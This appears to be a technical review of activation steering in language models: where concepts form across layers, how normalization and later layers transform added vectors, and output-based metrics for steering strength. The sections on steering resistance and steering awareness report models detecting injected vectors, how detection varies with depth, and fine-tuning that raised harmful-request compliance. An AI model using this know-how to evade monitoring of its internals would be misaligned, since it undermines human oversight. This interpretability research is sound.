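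The three contrast pairs from the earlier sections, which had the mean states (4, 1) and (1, 2), have a separation of 2.74 and a coherence of 0.80. At the second layer of that example, where every state lies twice as far from its group's mean, separation falls to 1.37 and coherence to 0.63. If this layer directly followed the first, the velocity without smoothing would be −1.37. For sarcasm, separation would be zero until the layer that writes the third coordinate, where velocity would turn positive. A high coherence score can mislead, because the largest variation may be unrelated to the concept. For example, a mixture of long and short texts could produce a high score.

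A zone is a stretch of layers around one peak in separation, bounded by the low points on either side. Henry found an average of 2.20 zones per concept-model pair. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, temporal order peaks at layers 4 and 12. Credibility in GPT-2-XL peaks at layers 9 and 45 of 48, so one could say it forms at 19% or 94% of the model's depth.

The two peaks also give different steering vectors. In 34 cases with more than one peak, the average cosine similarity between the shallow direction and the deep one ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. Henry can't say whether these are two separate features or one that rotates gradually. He had predicted that the shallow direction would reflect individual words, and compared it with the embeddings of words such as "reliable" and "dubious". The similarity was about 0.02 at both depths, which doesn't support the prediction. The test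 is crude, though, because even the first block may rewrite what it takes from an embedding.

The number of peaks depends on how large a bump must be to count. Henry counts any peak that rises above its surroundings by at least 0.5% of the maximum separation. In GPT-2-XL, this gives ten zones for the seven concepts, while a 10% threshold gives seven, one for each concept. The zones are defined to cover the whole network, starting at the first block, so they can't identify a layer where a concept has not yet begun to form.

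Henry expected that removing a concept's direction in the middle of a zone would suppress the concept with the least damage to unrelated predictions, but the results didn't support this. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the direction persisted after the zone, so removing it worked about equally well at any later layer. Damage was lowest near the end of the model, so the best layer for intervening was after the zone. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more.

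None of Henry's seven predictions was supported. In the first version, he had counted one as supported and another, that concepts form in a similar order in different models, as partly supported. When he recomputed the typical rank correlation between a model's order and the average order, it fell from 0.47 to 0.05. Dating each concept by its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone raises the correlation to 0.43, so even the order of formation depends on how formation is defined. In a companion paper with 17 concepts, Henry rates the predictions about order and about the middle of the zone as partly supported.

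Part of the evidence that zones have a causal role is also circular, as Henry acknowledges. The method selects layers where the group means differ, removes that difference, and then finds that the means differ less. In the one test on the models' own next-token predictions, removing the direction at a peak had no more effect than removing it at comparison layers. Another weakness is that the contrast pairs for moral valence mostly set good against bad. They therefore measure whether a text is morally good or bad, and a text with no moral content belongs to neither group.

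### What the first layers build

The clearest cases of formation involve words that the tokenizer splits. GPT-2 receives "sapiens" as "sap" and "iens", and neither embedding contains the meaning of the whole. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out part of how the first layer joins such pieces by examining the weights, without running the model. In simplified form, the score that decides how much token i attends to an earlier token j is

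score(i, j) = eᵢ W eⱼᵀ + other terms, most of which depend on the tokens' positions

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the two embeddings and W is a matrix specific to each attention head. With "iens" as token i, they computed the first term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In one head, "sap" scored highest and "Al", as in "Aliens", came second. For "Jackson", the same head favoured Peter, Jesse and Michael. The positional terms favour nearby tokens, so the head attends most to a matching piece that comes just before.

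This head's scores also predicted well which pairs of tokens are common on the web, with an AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kamoda and colleagues looked only at the first layer of a 12-layer model. Their result explains which pieces attend to each other but not how the meaning of the whole word arises. Later layers may well help build that meaning. Still, the embedding is a layer that comes before a split word forms.

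Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, compared concepts with relations in Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders to split each layer's state into features, then linked features in adjacent layers that rose and fell together over the tokens of a prompt. The linked features formed groups for concepts, such as China or the word "love", and for relations, such as "capital city" or "translate into French". The groups for 8 of the 10 countries and for all the words and verbs began in the first layer. Most relation groups occupied only the last quarter to half of the network.

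The groups were tested by switching one off and strengthening another. When the prompt asked for the capital of China, replacing China with Nigeria in this way made the model answer "Abuja". For facts about countries, swapping the country produced the intended answer 96% of the time, swapping the relation 93%, and swapping both at once 90%. For verbs, the corresponding rates were only 48%, 23% and 19%.

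Deng and colleagues suggest that abstract relations form later than concrete things. Features for the countries and words appeared in the first layer, as expected, since the prompts contained them. The prompts also contained the words "capital city", yet that relation's features appeared late. These features may help produce an answer of the right kind, such as a city, rather than recognize what the question is about. Consistent with this, the model tended to repeat the English word when the researchers switched off a translation group. The method may also miss a weak early trace of the relation, because it keeps only the five strongest features per token at each layer. The study used few examples and partly hand-picked groups, mostly in one small model.

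### Which concepts have a "before"

If the prompt names a concept in a single token, the embedding already contains the concept, so there is no earlier layer at which to intercept it. When the word is split into several tokens, only the embedding and perhaps a few early layers come before the concept forms.

When the model computes an answer from several words, it is easier to tell when the answer has not yet formed at a given token position. In the calendar problems, the final token can't contain the answer until attention has brought in the month and the interval. Experiments that block attention or replace the state at the source word show how late this happens, without requiring a threshold for probe performance.

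For emotions, credibility and most personality traits, "before it forms" doesn't refer to a definite layer. The layer depends on the test and the threshold, and there may be several peaks. An operator who wants to prevent an angry reply can at least target a better-defined point, when the emotion turns into a word. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering works best between layers 14 and 22, and the emotion word reaches the logit lens's top candidates at layer 23. A vector added in that range can still change how the model replies, although it comes too late to stop the model from representing the emotion.

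## What the added vector does to later layers

A vector added at layer 15 of 32 passes through seventeen more layers before it affects a word. These layers may leave it as it is, turn it into something else or work against it. Since layers only ever add to the residual stream, one equation covers all three cases. Let uₖ be what layer k adds without steering and u′ₖ what it adds with steering. At the steered token, steering at layer l changes the state at a later layer m by

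Δhₘ = αv + (u′ₗ₊₁ − uₗ₊₁) + … + (u′ₘ − uₘ)

The first term is the added vector v, which stays in the sum through the final layer. The other terms are the later layers' responses to it. If these responses are small, the edit reaches the final layer unchanged. If they are large and point in another direction, they change the edit's direction. If they point against v, they undo the edit.

### Normalization turns lengths into angles

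A layer can respond only to what it reads. Before attention and again before the MLP, the model makes a normalized copy of the state, and the layer reads this copy instead of the state itself. In Llama models, apart from a set of learned weights, the copy is

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the state and d is its number of coordinates. The copy has the length √d however long the state is, so it contains only the state's direction.

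Now add a vector of length a at a right angle to h. This is a reasonable simplification, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the new state has the length √(‖h‖² + a²), and it has turned by an angle θ with tan θ = a / ‖h‖. The features that were already in the state keep their size in the stream. In the normalized copy, however, they shrink by the factor

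‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²) = cos θ

A vector of length 5 therefore has very different effects on a short state and a long one:

| | State of length 10 | State of length 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Length after steering | 11.2 | 40.3 |
| Angle by which the state turns | 26.6° | 7.1° |
| Shrinkage of the other features, as the next block reads them | 11% | 0.8% |

The shrinkage may partly explain why text breaks down when steering is too strong. A vector of length 30 would turn the shorter state by 72 degrees and leave the other features at 32% of their former size, so the next block would receive little of what the earlier layers computed.

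A vector that points in the same direction as the state doesn't change the next block's input, because the block reads a normalized copy of the state. If the vector lengthens the state from 10 to 15, the block's output stays the same, but its size relative to the state falls by a third.

### Why the same α means less at later layers

States usually get longer as they pass through the network. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that states in GPT-2-XL grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes them nearly five times as long. If a unit-length vector with α = 5 turns a state by 26.6 degrees at layer 5, the same turn at layer 41 takes an α of about 24.

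The growth also dilutes a vector that is already in the stream. If a vector had half the length of the state at layer 5 and no later layer responded to it, it would turn the state by only 6 degrees by layer 41. A vector keeps its influence only if later layers read it and add more in a similar direction. Whether they do depends on the direction, since the MLPs in the middle of Claude amplified J-lens vectors far more strongly than random ones.

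Heimersheim and Turner suggest that the state's growth is a way of getting rid of old information. To delete a feature, a block would have to add its exact negative, but the block receives a normalized input, which doesn't show the feature's original size. A feature of size 2 in a state of length 10 looks the same after normalization as one of size 8 in a state of length 40. It is easier to add larger new features, so that the old ones make up a smaller share of the state. If this is right, later layers are more likely to outweigh a steering vector than to erase it.

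They call this explanation a guess, and the pattern has exceptions. In some models from EleutherAI, a research group, the states became shorter over part of the network, so some blocks must be able to cancel part of the existing state. They found better evidence for where the growth comes from. In GPT-2-XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, and the outputs of the MLPs in layers 30–43 grow from layer to layer even when the inputs are random and of constant length. Much of the growth therefore seems to be built into the weights, and a steering vector doesn't automatically grow with the state.

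A difference-of-means vector partly corrects for the growth in the state's length if researchers recompute it at each layer without rescaling it, because longer states tend to have larger differences. Scaling the vector to length one removes that correction. Researchers can instead set the strength as a share of the state's length. In their emotion experiments, Wang and colleagues used 12%, which turns the state by about 7 degrees. The strengths of 6 and 12 in *From Behavior to Mechanism* would turn a typical state at layer 40 by about 26 and 45 degrees.

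### Direction carries the concept

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction of a state and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two effects. They write r for the length of the state and c for the cosine between the state and the steering vector, which has length one. To raise that cosine to a target γ, one has to add the vector with the strength

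α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The required α is proportional to the length of the state. For a state with c = 0 and a target of γ = 0.447, α is 5 when the length is 10 and 20 when the length is 40. In both cases, the state turns by 26.6 degrees.

Linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity were trained on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test whether a state's direction or its length carries the concept. Probes given states scaled to length one were about as accurate as probes given the original states, while probes given only the length were close to chance. This is what one would expect if later layers read only the normalized copy of each state.

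In another experiment, longer states gave more stable text with nearly the same amount of steering. Aparin and Gaintseva turned every state to the same γ and then multiplied its length by a factor β. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while steering success varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points across all the β values they tried.

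They suggest that a longer state has more room for the other information the model needs. That explanation is incomplete, because β leaves the proportions within the state unchanged, and the next block reads the same normalized copy at any β. Length can matter only when blocks add their outputs to the stream, since the same output changes a longer state proportionally less. A longer state may therefore protect the original content from layers that are working with a disturbed input. Turning a state from c = 0 to γ = 0.7 at constant length shrinks its other features to 71% of their original size. Setting β = 1.2 raises this to 86%. Ordinary addition leaves them at full size and makes the state 40% longer.

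The result matters less for ordinary steering, where every token receives the same vector. Restoring the original length after that kind of addition made little difference to the text. Another drawback of a fixed α is that it turns long states less than short ones. The length of the state at the last prompt token varied by 6–9% around its average in the Llama and Qwen models but by 53% in Gemma-2-9B. With that much variation, adding a vector of length 5 might turn a state of length 5 by 45 degrees and a state of length 15 by 18 degrees.

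Aparin and Gaintseva steered only at 75% depth. Their experiments can't show whether length matters more when half the network is still to come.

### Vectors trained for a single layer

A difference of means might work badly at some layers because it is a poor vector there, even if a better one exists. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, reduced this problem by training the vector. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to maths problems, but they froze all the weights and let the training change only one vector at one layer. They repeated this for every layer of two models. The figures are average accuracies on six maths benchmarks, in percent, with layers counted from 0:

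| What the training changed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| A vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| A vector at the best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| A vector at the next-to-last layer | 36.9 | 20.1 |
| A vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All the weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

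Adding a single vector at almost any layer recovers most of the gain from full training. In Qwen, adding it at any layer from 0 to 22 gave an accuracy between 35% and 40%. The best layers are near the middle in Qwen and about a third of the way through Llama, but their advantage is small.

Some of the gain has little to do with reasoning. In these tests, the models sampled each token at random according to its probability. When they always chose the most likely token instead, the untrained models already scored 24.8% (Qwen) and 21.5% (Llama). Llama's first-layer vector, which scored 21.0% with random sampling, may therefore have done little more than make the model less random. The best single-layer vectors still raised the scores to 43.9% in Qwen and 26.6% in Llama when the models always chose the most likely token, a much smaller improvement for Llama.

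Steering may work at so many layers because an early vector travels forward and becomes the vector that training would have found later. Sinii and colleagues tested this by recording how steering at one layer shifted the states at all later layers, then comparing those shifts with the vectors trained there. In Qwen, the shift from the layer 14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the layer 15 vector, but only 0.23 with the layer 17 vector and 0.11 with the layer 20 vector. A cosine of 0.11 is an angle of 84 degrees, so the shift at layer 20 is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there.

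Almost perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect, as earlier work found for vectors that make a model write code. The researchers therefore trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither worked as well as the original, which supports their conclusion that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms.

Although later layers transform the vectors through different mechanisms, vectors added at different earlier layers end up pushing the output in roughly the same direction. At the output of Qwen's last layer, the average shifts caused by vectors at any two earlier layers had a cosine of at least 0.75. The vector trained at the last layer was the exception, with a cosine of about 0.21 to the others. It has no later layers to act on, so it can only change the scores of tokens. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely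 as the first word of the answer, and adding "To" to the prompt without any steering gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

Normalization also interfered with some vectors in Qwen. Vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while those trained at the layers on either side reached more than 35%. Most of this drop disappeared when Sinii and colleagues trained the vector just after the normalization step at the start of layer 25. The shift from a layer 22 vector goes through the same step, but only after two more blocks have transformed it. A poor result at one layer can therefore depend on the step that follows, and doesn't necessarily mean that the layer lacks the relevant concept.

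### Recovering in the middle of an answer

The effect of an edit doesn't always persist through later layers, and a model can also correct itself over several tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate probabilities. At every generated token, they added a vector for an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. In one case, steered with a feature for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to write about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation of probability while the steering continued.

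The researchers chose a strength for each feature at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A second language model scored the answers and counted explicit restarts. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, restarted and improved in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the result doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder. The counts leave out any silent recovery in which the text drifts back to the topic.

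Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated steering strength, since weaker steering gives the model little to correct and stronger steering makes the text repetitive. A prompt telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful restarts to 14.8%.

The sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues added its vectors at layer 33 because this gave better answers and clearer recoveries. They hypothesize that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process the disturbance and perhaps correct it. In Gemma-2-27B, they likewise chose layer 22 over layer 34 because it produced more recoveries.

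This is weak evidence that early edits are easier to correct. The researchers acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing the results could introduce bias, and they don't report recovery rates for the two Llama layers. A vector from layer 50 may also represent something slightly different at layer 33, and that difference alone could make the edit easier to correct.

Their control experiment suggests that much of the correction doesn't happen in the later layers of a single forward pass. They gave the off-topic beginnings of steered answers to Llama without steering, as if it had written them itself. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and the restarts nearly always improved the answer. With steering, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Reading off-topic text can therefore be enough to trigger a restart, and the steering vector makes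 restarts rarer and less successful.

Steering at a later layer may not be safer from correction, because at each token the layers below the steering layer process the text so far without the added vector. Steering at layer 50 leaves 50 such layers, compared with 33 at layer 33. If restarts begin when these layers process the text, steering later could even make restarts more likely.

Having on-topic text to follow seems to explain only part of why the model stays on topic after a restart. With steering switched on, continuations scored 54.5 on average after the model's own correction, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered answer, and 8.7 with no on-topic text to follow. The wording of the correction may explain the difference between the first two scores, or the model may be counteracting the vector internally.

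There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to successful restarts. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random features did not lower it. But about half of the 26 were more active in on-topic text, so they don't form a simple detector of disturbances.

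### Noticing the vector does not stop it

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested whether models resist steering better when they can detect it. They first fine-tuned seven models to say whether a vector had been injected and what concept it represented, using difference-of-means vectors for 500 concepts, added at about two-thirds depth. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. None of the seven models reported an injection in the unsteered runs of that test.

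The trained models were easier to steer. The researchers asked five of them 150 factual questions while steering towards a wrong answer. Averaged over six steering strengths, the share of wrong answers that matched the target rose in every model, from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma-2-9B and from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison exaggerates the loss of resistance, because strong steering often made the original models write gibberish, which doesn't count as the target answer. The fine-tuning also raised Qwen2.5-32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering. The experiment shows that the ability to report a vector didn't protect these models, but it can't show that awareness itself makes steering easier.

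The added vectors also changed form in the experiments where models detected injections. In Gemma-2-9B, vectors for different concepts were added at layer 28 of 42. The shifts they caused gradually turned towards one shared direction, with the cosine rising from about 0.2 at that layer to about 0.75 at layer 41. A matrix and a constant vector, fitted on other concepts, predicted the final shift with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the original vector.

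Fonseca Rivera and Africa then added vectors directly at layer 41. Adding the predicted shift gave about a 50% probability of a report, the same as ordinary steering at layer 28. Adding the original vector gave 33%, close to the 31% for random noise. So the layers in between had turned the concept into a signal the model could report. Before fine-tuning, these layers transformed the vector just as predictably, but into a different direction. Fine-tuning seems to have redirected existing computation more than it added a new detector.

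### Does leaving more layers help or hurt?

A vector has more ways to affect the output when more layers follow it. The clearest example among the reasoning vectors is in Qwen, where moving the vector from the last layer to the next-to-last raised accuracy from 29.4% to 36.9%. The benefit largely disappears much further back. Layer 0 has 27 more layers after it than the last layer does, but a vector there did slightly worse than one at the next-to-last layer. These vectors were trained and could adapt to the layers after them, unlike a difference of means, which at an early layer may not contain the concept at all.

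The argument against leaving many layers after the edit has less support. Only Llama-3.3-70B recovered at a substantial rate, and even then fewer than 4% of its steered answers restarted and improved. Later layers may still correct some edits without any sign in the text. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which later layers compensated for a deleted layer in this way.

Steering late wouldn't reliably hide a vector from a model trained to detect it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested detection at several depths, Gemma-2-9B detected 98% of injections at half depth and all of them at 83% depth. Llama-3-8B detected 35% at half depth, 88% at two-thirds depth and 77% at 83% depth. Gemma's detections at a quarter of the depth are uninformative because it also reported an injection in every unsteered run.

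On this evidence, the risk that later layers will correct an edit is a poor reason to move it away from the middle. The choice of strength deserves more care, because state vectors are usually shorter in earlier layers, so the same α turns them further. Gradients can estimate how strongly a small push at each layer would affect the output, but a vector that turns a state by 26 degrees is too large for that estimate to be reliable.

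## What is missing without a softmax

If steering raises the probability of "wedding" from 20% to 40%, anyone can compare that change with a change in another model. An edit at layer 15 has no comparable measure. A researcher can report that the vector turned the state by 26 degrees, but a turn of that size may transform the text or not change it at all, depending on the direction. There is also no agreed way to measure how much "wedding" the state at layer 15 contains. Both problems arise because the model turns its state into probabilities only after the last layer.

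### What the softmax does for the output

The softmax makes the output probabilities sum to 1, so 20% means the same thing in every prompt and every model. A token such as "wedding" can therefore gain probability only if other tokens lose it. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Probabilities also come with a natural measure of distance, the KL divergence:

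KL(p‖p′) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

where p holds the probabilities before steering and p′ those after it. The formula weights each token by how likely it was to begin with. Halving the probability of a token that had 40% adds 0.28 to the sum, while halving that of a token that had 0.01% adds 0.00007.

The numbers in the residual stream have no fixed total and can be negative, so a researcher can add a vector for weddings without taking anything else away. The obvious way to measure the distance between two states is to take the length of their difference. This treats all directions alike, although later layers respond to some far more than to others.

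### Attention and normalization are no substitute

Every attention head contains a softmax, but it divides a fixed total among token positions, not concepts. In a calendar problem, a head at the final token might give 70% of its attention to "January", 20% to "Four" and 10% to the other words (these numbers are invented). The weights determine how much the head draws from each position, but they don't determine what information it finds there.

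With normalization, adding a large feature shrinks the others in a block's input, but it doesn't produce shares that sum to one. A model can have more concept directions than coordinates, so the directions overlap. Suppose the state is (1, 0) and three concepts have directions at 0, 45 and −45 degrees to it. The squared cosine, the usual measure of how much of a state lies along a direction, gives 100%, 50% and 50%, or 200% in total.

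### What a state does not show

One consequence is that α has no common unit. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tried strengths of up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, whose states are shorter at the chosen layer. State length can also differ a lot between nearby layers of the same model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which steers with features from sparse autoencoders, states in a 2-billion-parameter model were about 75 long at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same list of settings therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

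*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by expressing α as a share of the state's length, as some experiments in earlier sections did. The paper couldn't use that scale for competing methods that rotate the state or move it part of the way towards a target. The scale also doesn't measure the effect of a push, since a push of 30% along a direction that later layers don't use doesn't change the output.

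A state also gives no probability that a concept is present. A probe does output one, but that number depends on the probe's training examples. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere texts gives a new text a 90% chance of being sarcastic, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the texts it is used on are sarcastic, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

Finally, nothing in the state shows that the model would never produce it on its own. If a researcher adds a vector a thousand times as long as the state, the next block processes the result like any other input. Researchers usually notice the damage only in the output. The sycophancy study, for instance, flags a setting as degraded when the model's accuracy falls to about chance and the vector does little better than random vectors.

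Billa measured such damage as the KL divergence that steering caused on 50 unrelated prompts, then divided the gain in the target's probability by it. For sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B and zero at layer 13. The ratio is a sensible way to compare layers, but computing it requires steering at each layer first.

### What each lens assumes about the skipped layers

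The lenses all apply the output's softmax to an estimate of the final state, but they differ in how they fill in the skipped layers:

| Lens | What replaces the remaining layers | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A concept already has the direction it will have at the output | Unreliable in early layers |
| Tuned lens | A correction trained to imitate the final prediction | What predicts the output is what the state contains | Tends to skip intermediate steps |
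| Jacobian lens | The average effect of a small nudge | One linear effect is a fair summary for all prompts | Noisy in early layers |
| R-lens | The same, with some derivatives simplified | The simplifications remove more error than they add | No advantage in the smallest models tested |

The logit lens makes the strongest assumption, and it can fail for a whole model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, cites BLOOM and OPT as the cases that Belrose and colleagues found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that the other lenses share the Jacobian lens's restriction to single tokens.

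The percentages from a lens are easy to misread. If a state contains "spider" and "web" equally strongly, the softmax gives each of them at most 50%. Adding a third concept lowers both, although the state contains as much of them as before. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* skips the softmax when testing whether a particular concept is present. It compares the state with that concept's J-lens vector alone and checks whether the score passes a threshold. This avoids the competition between tokens, but someone has to choose the threshold.

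The Jacobian lens calculates the effect of a nudge by working backwards from the last layer, and errors can build up on the way to the early layers. The R-lens, introduced in the August 2026 blog post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, simplifies that calculation. It treats the divisor in each main normalization step as a constant and replaces the curved activation function in the MLP with a straight line. Where the MLP multiplies two signals, the R-lens splits the credit evenly between them.

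In the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the token "Jordan" from layer 4, but the Jacobian lens showed it only from layer 20. At the token "Verona" in another prompt, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below a thousand other tokens.

The researchers also tested whether the models use these directions. For 30 two-step questions, they removed the direction of the intermediate concept from the state and measured how much accuracy fell. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian-lens or logit-lens direction. So at least some early noise comes from the lens and not from the state, and the same may be true of the noise in the first third of Claude's layers. An operator who used the Jacobian lens to decide when "basketball" forms could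 be sixteen layers late.

Lenses based on derivatives may help less in small models. In the blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers on the main measure. The first version of the test fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 sequences of text and the second used 150, while Anthropic used about a thousand prompts, so the failure isn't conclusive.

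### Measuring an edit by what it does to the output

A more principled remedy is to leave the softmax where it is and calculate how far an edit at layer 15 will move the output. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) worked out the geometry of the last layer and left the intermediate layers to future research. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) have since derived the same measure for those layers.

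The derivation has three steps. First, adding αv to the state changes the logits z by roughly

Δz ≈ αJv

where J is the Jacobian from this state to the logits. Unlike the matrix in the Jacobian lens, it belongs to one prompt and isn't an average.

Second, the softmax turns the changes in logits into changes in probability:

Δp ≈ FΔz, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The diagonal entries of F are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the rate at which token i's probability rises with its own logit. The off-diagonal entries are −pᵢpⱼ, which are negative because token i loses probability when the logit of another token j rises.

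Third, the KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term. Its leading term is

KL ≈ ½ ΔzᵀFΔz

Substituting the first step into this gives

KL ≈ (α²/2) vᵀGv, with G = JᵀFJ

The matrix G is the pullback of the softmax's measure of distance to layer 15. It assigns each direction at that layer a length based on how much the output changes. For a direction v, vᵀGv is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Billa's sensitivity score λ instead weights changes in all logits equally, including those of tokens the model would never choose.

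The formula lets edits along different directions v be compared on one scale, their KL divergence. Setting α = √(0.04 / vᵀGv) gives each edit a KL divergence of 0.02. Doubling a small α doubles the change in the concept but quadruples the KL divergence.

For a model with 4,096 numbers per state and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full J would have over 400 million entries at each position, so Shafran and Geva never build it. They calculate how v changes the logits, multiply that change by F and backpropagate the result through the network, which gives Gv.

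The KL estimate closely matched the observed values in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128. Steering vectors are a harder test because they change the output more than random directions of the same length, so the estimate should become inaccurate at a smaller α.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The KL divergence measures the whole change in the output, wanted or not. To measure the wanted part, Shafran and Geva make a list of tokens that express the concept. They write r for a vector with a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token. For a push of one unit along v, the total probability of the listed tokens changes by roughly

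rᵀFJv = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The standard deviations σ and the correlation all weight tokens by their current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the direction affects the output. The second, responsiveness, is how much room the context leaves for the concept. The third, alignment, is how well the changes in logits match the list.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "wedding", "meeting" and "game", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only "wedding" is on the list. A vector that raises the logit of "wedding" by one unit and leaves the others alone adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to its probability. In another context, where the probabilities are 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40, the same push adds only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099:

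| Probability of "wedding" | Change in the three logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 |
| 0.01 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.0099 |
| 0.2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 | +0.06 |
| 0.2 | (1, 2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |

In the fourth row, the vector raises the logit of "wedding" but makes the word less likely, because it raises the logit of "meeting" more. A vector that points towards a concept can therefore suppress it.

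Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts at five depths, from about 20% to 95% of the network. Capacity was concentrated in very few directions, which they counted with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. The ratio is 10 for ten equal eigenvalues and near 1 for one large eigenvalue among many tiny ones. The median was 23 for Qwen, 25 for Gemma, 30 for Mistral and 47 for Llama, about 1% of the available dimensions. It rose from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also found that a few directions dominate, using an approximation that covered only 50 directions in their larger models.

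Difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random directions, while directions from linear probes had only 38% more. This gap helps explain why accurate probes can give poor steering vectors, since later layers may hardly respond to the direction that best separates the examples.

To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva steered at increasing strengths and recorded which tokens gained probability. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. Random directions gave the same pattern, so the context seems to impose this limit. But 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, which can include many words that no reader would have expected.

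Responsiveness is highest when the listed tokens have a combined probability of 50%, and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches 0% or 100%. This makes it hard to identify edits that prevent an output. Well before an insult, the listed tokens have almost no probability, so the estimate for the next token is close to zero even if the edit would prevent the insult later. Shafran and Geva therefore also add up the effects over several later tokens.

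Alignment varied most with the context. The direction that would promote each concept most efficiently was calculated separately for eight neutral texts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. When applied in another context, the best direction from one context had less than 10% of the alignment of that context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

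This is a good reason to doubt that one fixed vector can work well in the early layers, but it doesn't prove it, because a direction optimized for a single context may transfer worse than a difference of means, which averages over many contexts. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for maths on many problems, and these worked even at the first layer.

Steering can have less effect at a position with more capacity if the alignment there is lower. An example is the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" with a steering vector for green. The final position has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment is only 0.14, against 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green" therefore has 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer that steering at the final position has, even though the word comes seven tokens earlier. This agrees with the experiments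 on months and rhymes, where editing the source word often worked better than editing the last position.

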